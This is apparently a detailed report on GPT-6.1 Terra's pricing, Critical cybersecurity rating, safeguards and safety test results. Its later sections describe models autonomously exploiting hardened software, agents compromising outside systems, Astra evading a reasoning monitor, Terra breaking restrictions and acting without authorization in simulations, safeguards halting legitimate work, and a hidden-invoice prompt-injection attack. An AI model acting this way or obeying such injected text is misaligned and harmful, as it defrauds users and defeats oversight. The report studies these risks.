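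Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists it at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with a 95% discount on cached input. Each of those rates is four times Terra's.

| US dollars per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output | Agents' Last Exam pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | 42.6% |
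| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, introductory price | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 45.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | 41.8% |

The pass rates come from Snorkel AI's leaderboard and slightly overstate how well Terra performs in general. Terra was ten points behind Opus 5.5 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, which covers a wider range of work.

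Anthropic had no close equivalent to Terra. Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 per task on version 4.3 of the index. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the next model down, cost only 9% less because it wrote about 60% more output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 is smaller still, but it scores only 36 on version 5.

The Chinese companies had cheap models, though their scores varied a good deal from test to test. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, three days before Terra. It completed 43.4% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, slightly more than Terra, but scored 46 on version 5 of the index, 12 points behind Opus 5.5. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 32. On FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek's model scored 28% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%, while Terra scored 42%.

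DeepSeek's main advantage is its price. An earlier version of its Flash model cost about $0.028 per task on the index, and Willison noted that models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much. A company that only needs to sort simple documents may not need a more capable model.

### Who moved first

The next table lists the main releases and price changes in order. For Opus 5.5, it uses the date of Artificial Analysis's article about the model's results.

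| Date in 2026 | Event | Input / output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% | $2 / $12 |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, with cheaper cached input | $2 / $10 |
| 13 October | Google opens Gemini 4 Argon to the public | $2 / $10 (introductory) |
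| 26 October | OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 |
| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 / $10 (introductory) |
| 10 November | Google opens Carbon to the public | $2 / $10 (introductory) |

When Google announced Carbon, it gave access only to a small group of cyber defenders. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* that Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program, which lets organizations such as internet providers use new models early to fix flaws in their systems. Other developers had to wait until 10 November, the date of Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Most of OpenAI's customers therefore couldn't have switched to Carbon during the first two weeks after Terra's release, whatever its price.

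There is no direct evidence that Carbon led OpenAI to lower Terra's price. Neither EconoTimes' report on the price nor TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) connects the two models. OpenAI may have known that Carbon was coming, and companies sometimes time launches to get ahead of each other, but timing alone doesn't show a cause. OpenAI's stated aim was to make high-volume automation, such as processing invoices, more practical.

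Argon is a better candidate, because Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days before Terra came out (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the launch as an attempt to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic. But Argon's introductory price was the same as OpenAI had been charging for Sol since September, so if either company was copying the other, it was Google.

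### The gap between Sol and Terra

A more convincing reason for the price cut is that Terra had lost its price advantage within OpenAI's own lineup. In early September, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 for input and $20 for output, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Terra cost about half as much. OpenAI then replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with a better model at half the price, about the same as Terra's.

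| | Sol, input / output | Terra, input / output | Terra's price as a share of Sol's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early September | $4 / $20 | $2 / $12 | 50% / 60% |
| From 22 September | $2 / $10 | $2 / $12 | 100% / 120% |
| From 26 October | $2 / $10 | $1 / $5 | 50% / 50% |

Developers had little reason to use GPT-5.6 Terra during those five weeks. OpenAI had to make Terra much cheaper or drop it, and pricing it at half of Sol put the two tiers back roughly where they had been. This would explain the size of the cut and why it came in the autumn. If so, OpenAI would have cut the price even without Carbon.

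It doesn't explain why OpenAI halved the price of Sol. One likely reason is that Sol was no longer the flagship. Astra had taken that place at two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's price, so customers who wanted the best model now paid more, and OpenAI could use Sol to attract those who cared about cost. Anthropic may also have influenced the decision, because it launched Opus 5.5 on the same day as GPT-6 Sol. Both companies had presumably settled their prices by then, so the shared date doesn't show which was responding to the other.

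### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

The price of one company's best model is a poor guide to how fast AI is getting cheaper. OpenAI's top input price rose from $4 to $10 with Astra. Google also raised prices in May 2026, charging $1.50 for input and $9 for output on Gemini 3.5 Flash, three times the rates for Gemini 3 Flash. The new model also took more steps and so processed more input. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) found that running the whole Intelligence Index on it cost five and a half times as much as on Gemini 3 Flash.

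The price of a fixed level of ability, however, fell. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol scored about 47. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 48. OpenAI was therefore selling roughly the ability of Sol, its summer flagship, for a quarter of the price per token less than two months after replacing it.

A fourfold drop in seven weeks can't be a normal rate, because repeating it for a year would make tokens almost 30,000 times cheaper. Prices fall in steps when companies release new models, so the decline can look much steeper or shallower depending on which two dates are compared. The token price also doesn't reflect how much a model writes, so the saving per task could be larger or smaller than fourfold.

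Cheaper models from other companies may also have pushed prices down over a longer period. In April, Artificial Analysis found that three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were comparable to leading proprietary ones at between half and one-sixth of the price. These models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Several hosting companies can therefore sell the same model, and competition between them tends to push its price toward the cost of running it.

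### Pressure from cheaper rivals

Competition became much stronger over the summer. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two companies had held the lead on the Intelligence Index. Between early June and mid-July 2026, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai all came within ten points of first place, according to Artificial Analysis. The lowest price for a capable model also fell. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task, and within eight days three models beat that price: Grok 4.5 at $0.31, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21.

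Terra was more exposed to this than Astra. By October, GLM-5.3-Flash matched GPT-5.6 Terra's score on version 4.3 of the index at less than a fifth of the cost per task. OpenAI wants Terra to attract customers with large volumes of routine work, who have the most to gain from switching. Axios had already named cheap Chinese models as one source of pressure behind the July price cuts.

Cheap open-weight models may have looked like a bigger threat than they were. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. On version 5, which relies more on private tests, the gap was 12 points. Either the cheap models had benefited from tests whose questions were public, or the new tasks happen to suit them less well. Version 5 came out the day after Terra, so the cheap models still seemed close behind when OpenAI set Terra's price.

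GitHub put a different kind of pressure on prices two days after Terra's release with Copilot Fusion, which divides coding work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis scored it two points below Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task. Products like this make it easier to use the cheapest model for routine steps, so developers don't have to choose one model for the whole job.

### Cheaper computation and smaller models

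OpenAI's efficiency gains in July included a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the model. Three such reductions in a row would cut the cost by 49%, nearly enough to account for the October price. OpenAI could have managed that in three months, but there is no evidence that it did.

The uneven price cuts also suggest that cost wasn't the only consideration. OpenAI cut the price of cached input much more than its other prices, whereas an efficiency gain across all of Terra's work would lower every price by the same percentage. A saving specific to cached input, such as cheaper storage, could explain the difference. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now all charge exactly 5% of the input price for cached input on their main models. Three companies with different models and hardware are unlikely to have costs in the same ratio, so at least some of them probably matched a competitor. OpenAI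 moved to the 5% rate with GPT-6.1 Sol, a week after Opus 5.5 came out. If Opus 5.5 had that rate from the start, OpenAI was following Anthropic.

The new Terra may also be a smaller model than the old one. Companies often train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model can keep much of the large one's ability while using far less computation per token. Astra had been available since September, so OpenAI could have used its answers to train Terra. Terra's results fit this explanation, since it nearly equals Astra on Agents' Last Exam at a tenth of the price per token. At max effort, it wrote almost twice as many tokens as Sol on the Intelligence Index, as one might expect of a smaller model that needs more steps to reach an answer.

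None of this is strong evidence. Training can make a model of any size write longer or shorter answers, and better data could have improved Terra without a teacher model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either Terra, and price is a poor guide to it.

### Prices set to win customers

Google's introductory pricing shows that a price may reveal little about cost. The introductory rates for Argon and Carbon applied until 30 November, and on 1 December both models rose to $4 for input and $20 for output. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* explains that the promotion returned half of what customers spent as credits. The cost of running Carbon can't have doubled overnight. Google had accepted half the revenue for a few weeks to get developers to try its models.

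OpenAI had similar reasons to price Terra low. Developers build their harnesses and instructions around a particular model, and many will stay with it once their setup works. Two days after the release, OpenAI also began offering free API credits, which encourage developers to try its models. Unlike Google, OpenAI didn't describe its price as introductory.

OpenAI's batch service costs half the standard price, which gives a rough idea of the company's margin. If the batch price covers the cost of running the model, at least half of the standard price is left for research, training and profit. The true margin may be lower, because batch jobs can use processors that would otherwise be idle, while standard requests need an immediate answer. OpenAI could also be losing money on batch, though it would be odd to keep promoting a service that loses money on every request.

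The evidence best supports the explanation that OpenAI cut Terra's price for commercial reasons and could afford to because its costs had fallen. Halving Sol's price required a cheaper Terra, and cheap rivals gave OpenAI a reason not to wait.

### What changed by December

When Google raised Carbon's price in December, Terra went from costing half as much per token as Carbon to costing a quarter as much. For the last three weeks of November, developers who could wait for results could run Carbon through Google's batch service at Terra's standard rates of $1 for input, $0.05 for cached input and $5 for output. EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) reported the increase on 12 November, so customers had some warning.

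Google released Gemini 4 Neon on about 18 November at $3 and $15. Artificial Analysis found it slightly more capable than Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task. Neon's tokens cost 25% less than Carbon's at full price, so if Artificial Analysis used that price, Neon used about 11% more tokens per task. Google also released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at $1.50 and $7.50, which is the closest of the new series to Terra.

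Google competes most directly on price with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from an older series. It costs $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output until the end of the year. The table uses the earlier invoice example and again ignores cache writes.

| Model | Cost of 100,000 invoices |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4,300 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December | $4,300 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3,225 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, until 30 November | $2,150 |
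| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1,725 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1,612.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1,075 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $862.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $115 |

Companies divide text and images into tokens differently, so the same invoice may use a different number of tokens on each model. Extra charges can also change how the models rank on price. Google gives customers 5,000 free web searches a month and then charges $0.014 each, while OpenAI charges $0.01 from the first search. If all the invoices were processed in one month with one search each, the total would be $2,192.50 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and $2,075 on Terra. But OpenAI also bills for the tokens a search adds and Google doesn't, so Flash would be cheaper if each search added more than about 1,200 tokens.

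OpenAI may have done more than Google to make Terra less attractive. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and Artificial Analysis found that the pair made up most of the frontier for cost per task. Terra's higher effort settings were already off that frontier, probably because of GPT-6.1 Sol.

A new version of GPT-6.1 Sol could match Terra's cost on difficult work without a lower price per token. Terra cost only 24% less per task than Sol on version 5 of the index, so a new Sol that used a quarter fewer tokens than the old one would cost as little per task as Terra, and would probably give better answers.

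Most of the tokens in short, repetitive jobs are input, which a model can't reduce by reasoning more efficiently. The input alone for one invoice costs $0.0115 at GPT-6.1 Sol's rates, while Terra processes the same invoice for $0.01075, input and output together.

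## Why is it rated Critical for cybersecurity?

OpenAI rates GPT-6.1 Terra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, because it believes the model can attack well-protected computer systems without a person guiding it. The rating applies to the model without safeguards, while customers get a version with safeguards meant to block such attacks. GPT-6 Astra reached this level first, and tests of Astra show most clearly what Critical means in practice. Terra is cheaper and generally weaker, so it would probably score lower on the same tests.

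### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 as a guide to recognizing and planning for dangerous capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Each category has two levels, High and Critical, and a model can be at different levels in different categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) associates High in biology with a novice pursuing a known pathogen and Critical with an expert pursuing a new one.

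The cybersecurity levels refer to zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, and to exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. One way to reach High is to develop working remote exploits for zero-days, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them.
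- Given only a broad goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

A hardened system has protection beyond the usual defaults. A model doesn't qualify as Critical if it can only break into neglected servers, or if it needs an expert to point it at the right part of a program.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, and that development has to stop until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The framework doesn't forbid selling a Critical model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The public version of OpenAI's safeguards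 report leaves out details that could help attackers.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI's models improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

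GPT-5.6 Terra had the same High rating as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. In its tests, OpenAI found that Sol and Terra could discover flaws and build parts of exploits, but couldn't carry out whole attacks on their own.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. The company already had reason to be careful, because AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

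OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating for a model in the company's most expensive tier on 1 September, two days before that model's release. Terra, in the second-cheapest tier, followed eight weeks later, on 26 October.

### What Astra can do

OpenAI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench results come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the others from OpenAI's system card.

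| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks with many stages, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Sandbox Bench: flaws in software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: analyzing programs without their source code, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also had a large lead on the version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built from recent flaws. But it was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, succeeding 52% of the time on Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for Sol.

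These scores show a big improvement, but none directly shows that Astra crossed the Critical threshold. To test that directly, OpenAI's experts gave the model two widely used, hardened products, a browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to break into them. The experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

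Irregular, however, found that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. These results may differ from OpenAI's because of the setup. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 additional agents at very high effort and gave it the products' source code, which a real attacker could get for open-source software but not for most commercial products.

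OpenAI's two expert tests covered only two products, too few to count as "many", so the tests alone don't satisfy the first condition. The zero-days that Astra found for Irregular in databases, browsers and phones strengthen the case, but some of those targets had weaker protection. In September, the rating looked reasonable but somewhat cautious.

Better evidence came on 1 December. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and hadn't deliberately left a way in. In its blog post on the tests, the institute reported that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. It said the result supported the Critical rating for both models. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup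 error gave the models extra access at the start.

The institute didn't test Terra. It tested the Astra models and switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, so its results show how capable those models are, but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

### What the rating means for Terra

OpenAI says that Terra meets the Critical threshold. Terra may still be less capable than Astra, because the level has a minimum but no maximum. For example, OpenAI treated both GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol as High, although Luna was weaker and cost far less.

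Terra's general coding results make the rating plausible. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, but lower than Astra. If cybersecurity ability follows the same order, Terra would solve between Sol's 34 and Astra's 86 FrontierCyber challenges. But a coding benchmark can't show whether Terra reaches the Critical threshold.

OpenAI may also have preferred to be cautious. In August, it tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, before confirming it. If Terra is close to the Critical threshold, rating it too high inconveniences some customers, while rating it too low could leave a dangerous model with weaker protection. The addendum on Terra also covers a test based on difficult cybersecurity problems, but it measures whether the model stays within its assigned task, not how well it attacks.

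Terra is probably rated High for biological and chemical threats and below High for self-improvement, the other two categories. GPT-5.6 Terra had those ratings, and Astra's results give little reason to expect a smaller model to exceed them. Astra scored below the provisional threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical biological ability. It came closest on a test related to designing viruses for gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its results on the tests for the High level were mixed. It scored 48% on a laboratory troubleshooting test where a strong expert scores 36%, but 41% on another test where a strong expert scores 54%.

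To test Astra's capacity for self-improvement, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from its own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32, which is below the threshold OpenAI uses as a sign of High ability.

### The safeguards it shares with Astra

According to Pogorelec, Terra keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. They have to stop criminals from using the model to attack people, and stop the model from doing something unauthorized during an innocent task, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

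OpenAI's first protection against criminals is training the model to refuse to help them. Separate programs called classifiers then check conversations for signs of misuse, and OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate new ways of getting past these protections.

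To guard against unauthorized actions, OpenAI uses a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and checks its actions whenever it uses tools. The monitor can pause or stop a task. OpenAI developed the system for its own staff's use of Astra and then extended it to customers, which it says requires significant computing power.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can catch misbehavior only if the reasoning reveals it. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitor. Still, this ability makes the monitor a weaker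 protection.

The safeguards also get in the way of security professionals, who often need to do the same things as attackers. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work first, then extend access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. On 5 November, it added a separate model for this work. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model finds flaws, confirms that an attacker could exploit them and develops fixes, and OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits researchers set.

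### When legitimate work stops

Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task stops, as Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Terra has the same protections, so its users can expect similar interruptions.

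An occasional pause is a minor annoyance for someone using ChatGPT Work, but it matters more in the automated jobs that OpenAI recommends Terra for, because there may be nobody watching. If the monitor wrongly stopped one task in 10,000, a company with 100,000 invoices would have ten unfinished ones, or 100 if it stopped one in 1,000. The wasted tokens would cost about a dollar at most, but finding the unfinished invoices could take a long time.

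Restarting a stopped task can also cause errors. If Terra had already saved an invoice when the task stopped, a second attempt could enter it again, and the company might pay the supplier twice. A developer can avoid this by having the program record each completed step and check for an existing entry before it tries again.

A mistaken stop by the safeguards can waste more work on a longer task. Terra averaged about an hour per task on Agents' Last Exam, so a mistaken stop near the end could waste most of that hour unless the program had saved its progress. OpenAI says it will keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Until these become less common, a company with a strict deadline should leave time to repeat tasks or have a second model ready.

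Terra may refuse even short requests from IT staff, because a routine question, such as whether a known flaw affects the company's servers, can resemble preparation for an attack. If this happens often, the company can apply for access as a defender, though a small business may find it easier to use another tool.

### Should a Critical model be cheap and widely available?

The main argument against selling Terra so cheaply is that it could allow misuse on a larger scale. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems. Irregular didn't assess Terra or its price, but a lower price would add to the risk if Terra has similar abilities. Terra's input and output tokens cost a tenth as much as Astra's, so attacks with Terra would be cheaper unless it needed more than ten times as many tokens for each success.

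A low price probably helps mostly people who attack many targets, often smaller organizations with weaker defenses. The UK institute put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in its network test at $168, which almost any serious criminal could afford for a single attack. A thousand attacks at that rate would cost $168,000, but a model that could do the same work for a tenth of the cost would reduce the total to $16,800. Bulk attacks of this kind may not require Critical abilities.

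OpenAI says customers don't get those abilities. It concluded that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release, and it limits the most advanced cybersecurity work to approved users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published three weeks after Terra's release, presents blocking safeguards and monitoring as protection against misuse at scale.

How convincing this is depends on how well the layers work together. In a test with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests. At that rate, if attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Cheap tokens make repeated attempts more affordable, so refusals alone wouldn't be enough. But the test left out the classifiers, one answer is far from a complete attack, and repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances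 to notice and restrict the account.

OpenAI also argues that models with advanced cybersecurity abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do, and it says it reported the flaws that Astra found in its tests to the software's maintainers. This argument is a good reason to give security teams access to a capable model, but a weaker reason to sell Terra widely, because the standard version restricts the advanced work that defenders need. Wide access to Terra mostly helps with office work and coding.

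OpenAI has been much more careful with GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially offered the model to only a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks if misused. OpenAI and those worried about misuse therefore agree that not everyone should have unrestricted access to such abilities, but they disagree about whether safeguards can block access to them in a model that anyone can buy.

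Withdrawing Terra wouldn't remove the risk, because Astra would still be on sale with greater abilities and the same kind of safeguards. An attacker who could reliably get past those safeguards would have good reason to choose Astra for a difficult target. Terra adds to the risk mainly by being cheaper and having more users, which makes mistakes in OpenAI's monitoring more harmful. If OpenAI missed one malicious account in every million, it would miss ten times as many attackers with ten times as many accounts.

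## What did OpenAI's tests of its behaviour find?

GPT-6.1 Terra sometimes breaks rules to finish a task. In OpenAI's simulations, it violated restrictions in nearly 30% of runs, and it took unauthorized actions in 13.75% of cases after seeing messages from other AI agents. Wheatley, who reported both figures, describes them as a slight reduction in safety that came with the model's better abilities. OpenAI probably designed the simulations to prompt rule-breaking, so Terra should break rules much less often in ordinary office work.

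OpenAI's addendum on Terra covers much the same tests as the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which explains the methods behind many of them. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on almost all the tests of how it responds to people. Terra may share some of Astra's safety training, but it is a different model, so Astra's results are only a rough guide to Terra's behaviour.

### Harmful requests

OpenAI measures "safe completions", the share of cases in which the model's answers and actions stay within the company's safety policies. It uses this measure because a model doesn't always have to refuse a question about something dangerous. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products produce a toxic gas may need a warning, and the model can give one without explaining how to make more of the gas.

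The test conversations resemble difficult ones from real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so error rates are higher than in normal use. It also runs the test without system-level safeguards to see how the model behaves on its own. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol in every category.

A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so OpenAI also measures how helpful models are with legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. Astra improved on both measures. It was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. For example, entering a hospital's invoice for strong painkillers in the accounts is harmless, even though the invoice may contain alarming words.

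OpenAI tests how the model handles conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message makes the user's intention clear. The model has to notice the pattern as it develops and try to calm the situation. Astra did clearly better than its predecessor on this test too.

Another test covers agents, whose actions matter more than their final message. A model could send a fraudulent email and then tell the user that it won't help with the fraud. OpenAI therefore checks what the model does with its tools, including services connected to ChatGPT, and found that Astra was better at recognizing and avoiding harm.

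The image test uses forbidden requests that combine text and a picture. For example, "How do I make this?" is a harmless question until it accompanies a photo of a bomb. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The test is relevant to Terra because much of its input is screenshots and scans, though most of those contain nothing harmful.

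### Users under 18

OpenAI applies stricter rules when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The model shouldn't take part in romantic roleplay, encourage dangerous challenges or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need help, it should encourage them to talk to someone they trust, such as a parent or teacher.

The test has six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, graphic violence, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and activities. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, and improved most on eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities.

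OpenAI ran this test with the protections for teenagers switched on, so the results apply when the company has identified the user's age correctly. If OpenAI mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the stricter rules may not apply, and the model's answers may be less careful than the score suggests.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to do something it normally refuses to do. OpenAI runs two kinds of jailbreak test, both without the classifiers that check conversations in its products.

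The first uses a fixed set of prompts about biological threats, violence and cybersecurity. AI attackers, including a model called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to get past earlier OpenAI models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognize one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

In the second test, the attacker can read the model's answers and adapt over several messages. The attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

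Most businesses that use Terra for invoices don't have to worry much about jailbreaks by their own staff. The risk is greater when a company builds Terra into a public service, such as a customer service chatbot, because strangers can try to jailbreak it as often as the company allows.

### Health and mental health

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria written by doctors. The model might earn points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose points for inventing a dose. An AI grader checks each answer against the criteria and adds up the points.

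Astra's first HealthBench scores were wrong because of a misconfiguration. OpenAI corrected them on 22 September, almost three weeks after the launch, so any comparison between Terra and Astra should use the corrected values.

OpenAI tests responses about mental health by having another AI model play a user, who reacts to the model's answers and pushes the conversation in difficult directions. This can reveal problems that a single question would miss. For example, a model might respond well when someone first says they feel hopeless, but twenty messages later agree that nobody cares about them.

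Terra's addendum also includes a newer test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI also used it for the October update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the system card for Astra's launch doesn't list it.

### An instruction hidden in an invoice

Prompt injection is probably the most important of these risks for Terra, because the model reads so much text that other people wrote. OpenAI distinguishes two kinds. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or the developer. In an indirect injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page.

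Suppose a criminal sends a company an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. At the bottom, the criminal has written in pale gray that the supplier's bank account has changed and that any software reading the invoice should update the record before continuing. A clerk would probably overlook this line, but the screenshot that the harness sends to Terra includes it.

The model receives the screenshot in the same stream of tokens as the company's instructions. It has to infer from context that the line came from the sender of the invoice and has no authority. If the attack succeeds, Terra replaces the account number in the supplier's record, so the next payment goes to the criminal. It then enters the invoice correctly, so anyone who checks the amount and invoice number will find nothing wrong.

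To handle the invoice safely, a model should enter its details and tell the user that it includes a request to change the supplier's bank details. The model shouldn't ignore the request, because suppliers do sometimes change banks. The difficulty is treating the request as information about the invoice without obeying it.

The best available comparison covers the old Terra and Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the GPT-5.6 figures, from a 3 August update, and Astra's system card gives the Astra figure.

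| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |

The two documents give the same result for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures probably come from the same test. Attacks succeeded about 16 times as often against the old Terra as against Astra. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the smallest was slightly more resistant than the largest, so the new Terra's smaller size is no obvious reason to expect it to be easier to attack than Astra. But resistance depends on training, and attacks could still succeed much less often against Astra than against the new Terra.

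Even a low rate can be a problem for a company that processes many documents. If criminals sent 100 such invoices and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 97% at the old Terra's rate and 19% at Astra's. Real attackers may be less skillful than GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, but they may also find a trick that works and send it to thousands of companies.

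Astra's score may overstate its resistance to attacks, because OpenAI used GPT-Red in both training and testing. A model can become very good at resisting one attacker but remain vulnerable to another. To reduce this problem, OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models with its own automated attacks.

Direct injections are much less likely to succeed than indirect ones. They worked about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% against Astra. These rates have limited relevance for a company with 100,000 invoices, because the senders can use only indirect attacks.

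OpenAI calls prompt injection a hard, open problem and uses several layers of protection against it. In its example, a user gives an agent access to email for one task, and an attacker gets the agent to find bank statements there and share them. The harm depends on both how easily an attacker can fool the agent and what the agent can access.

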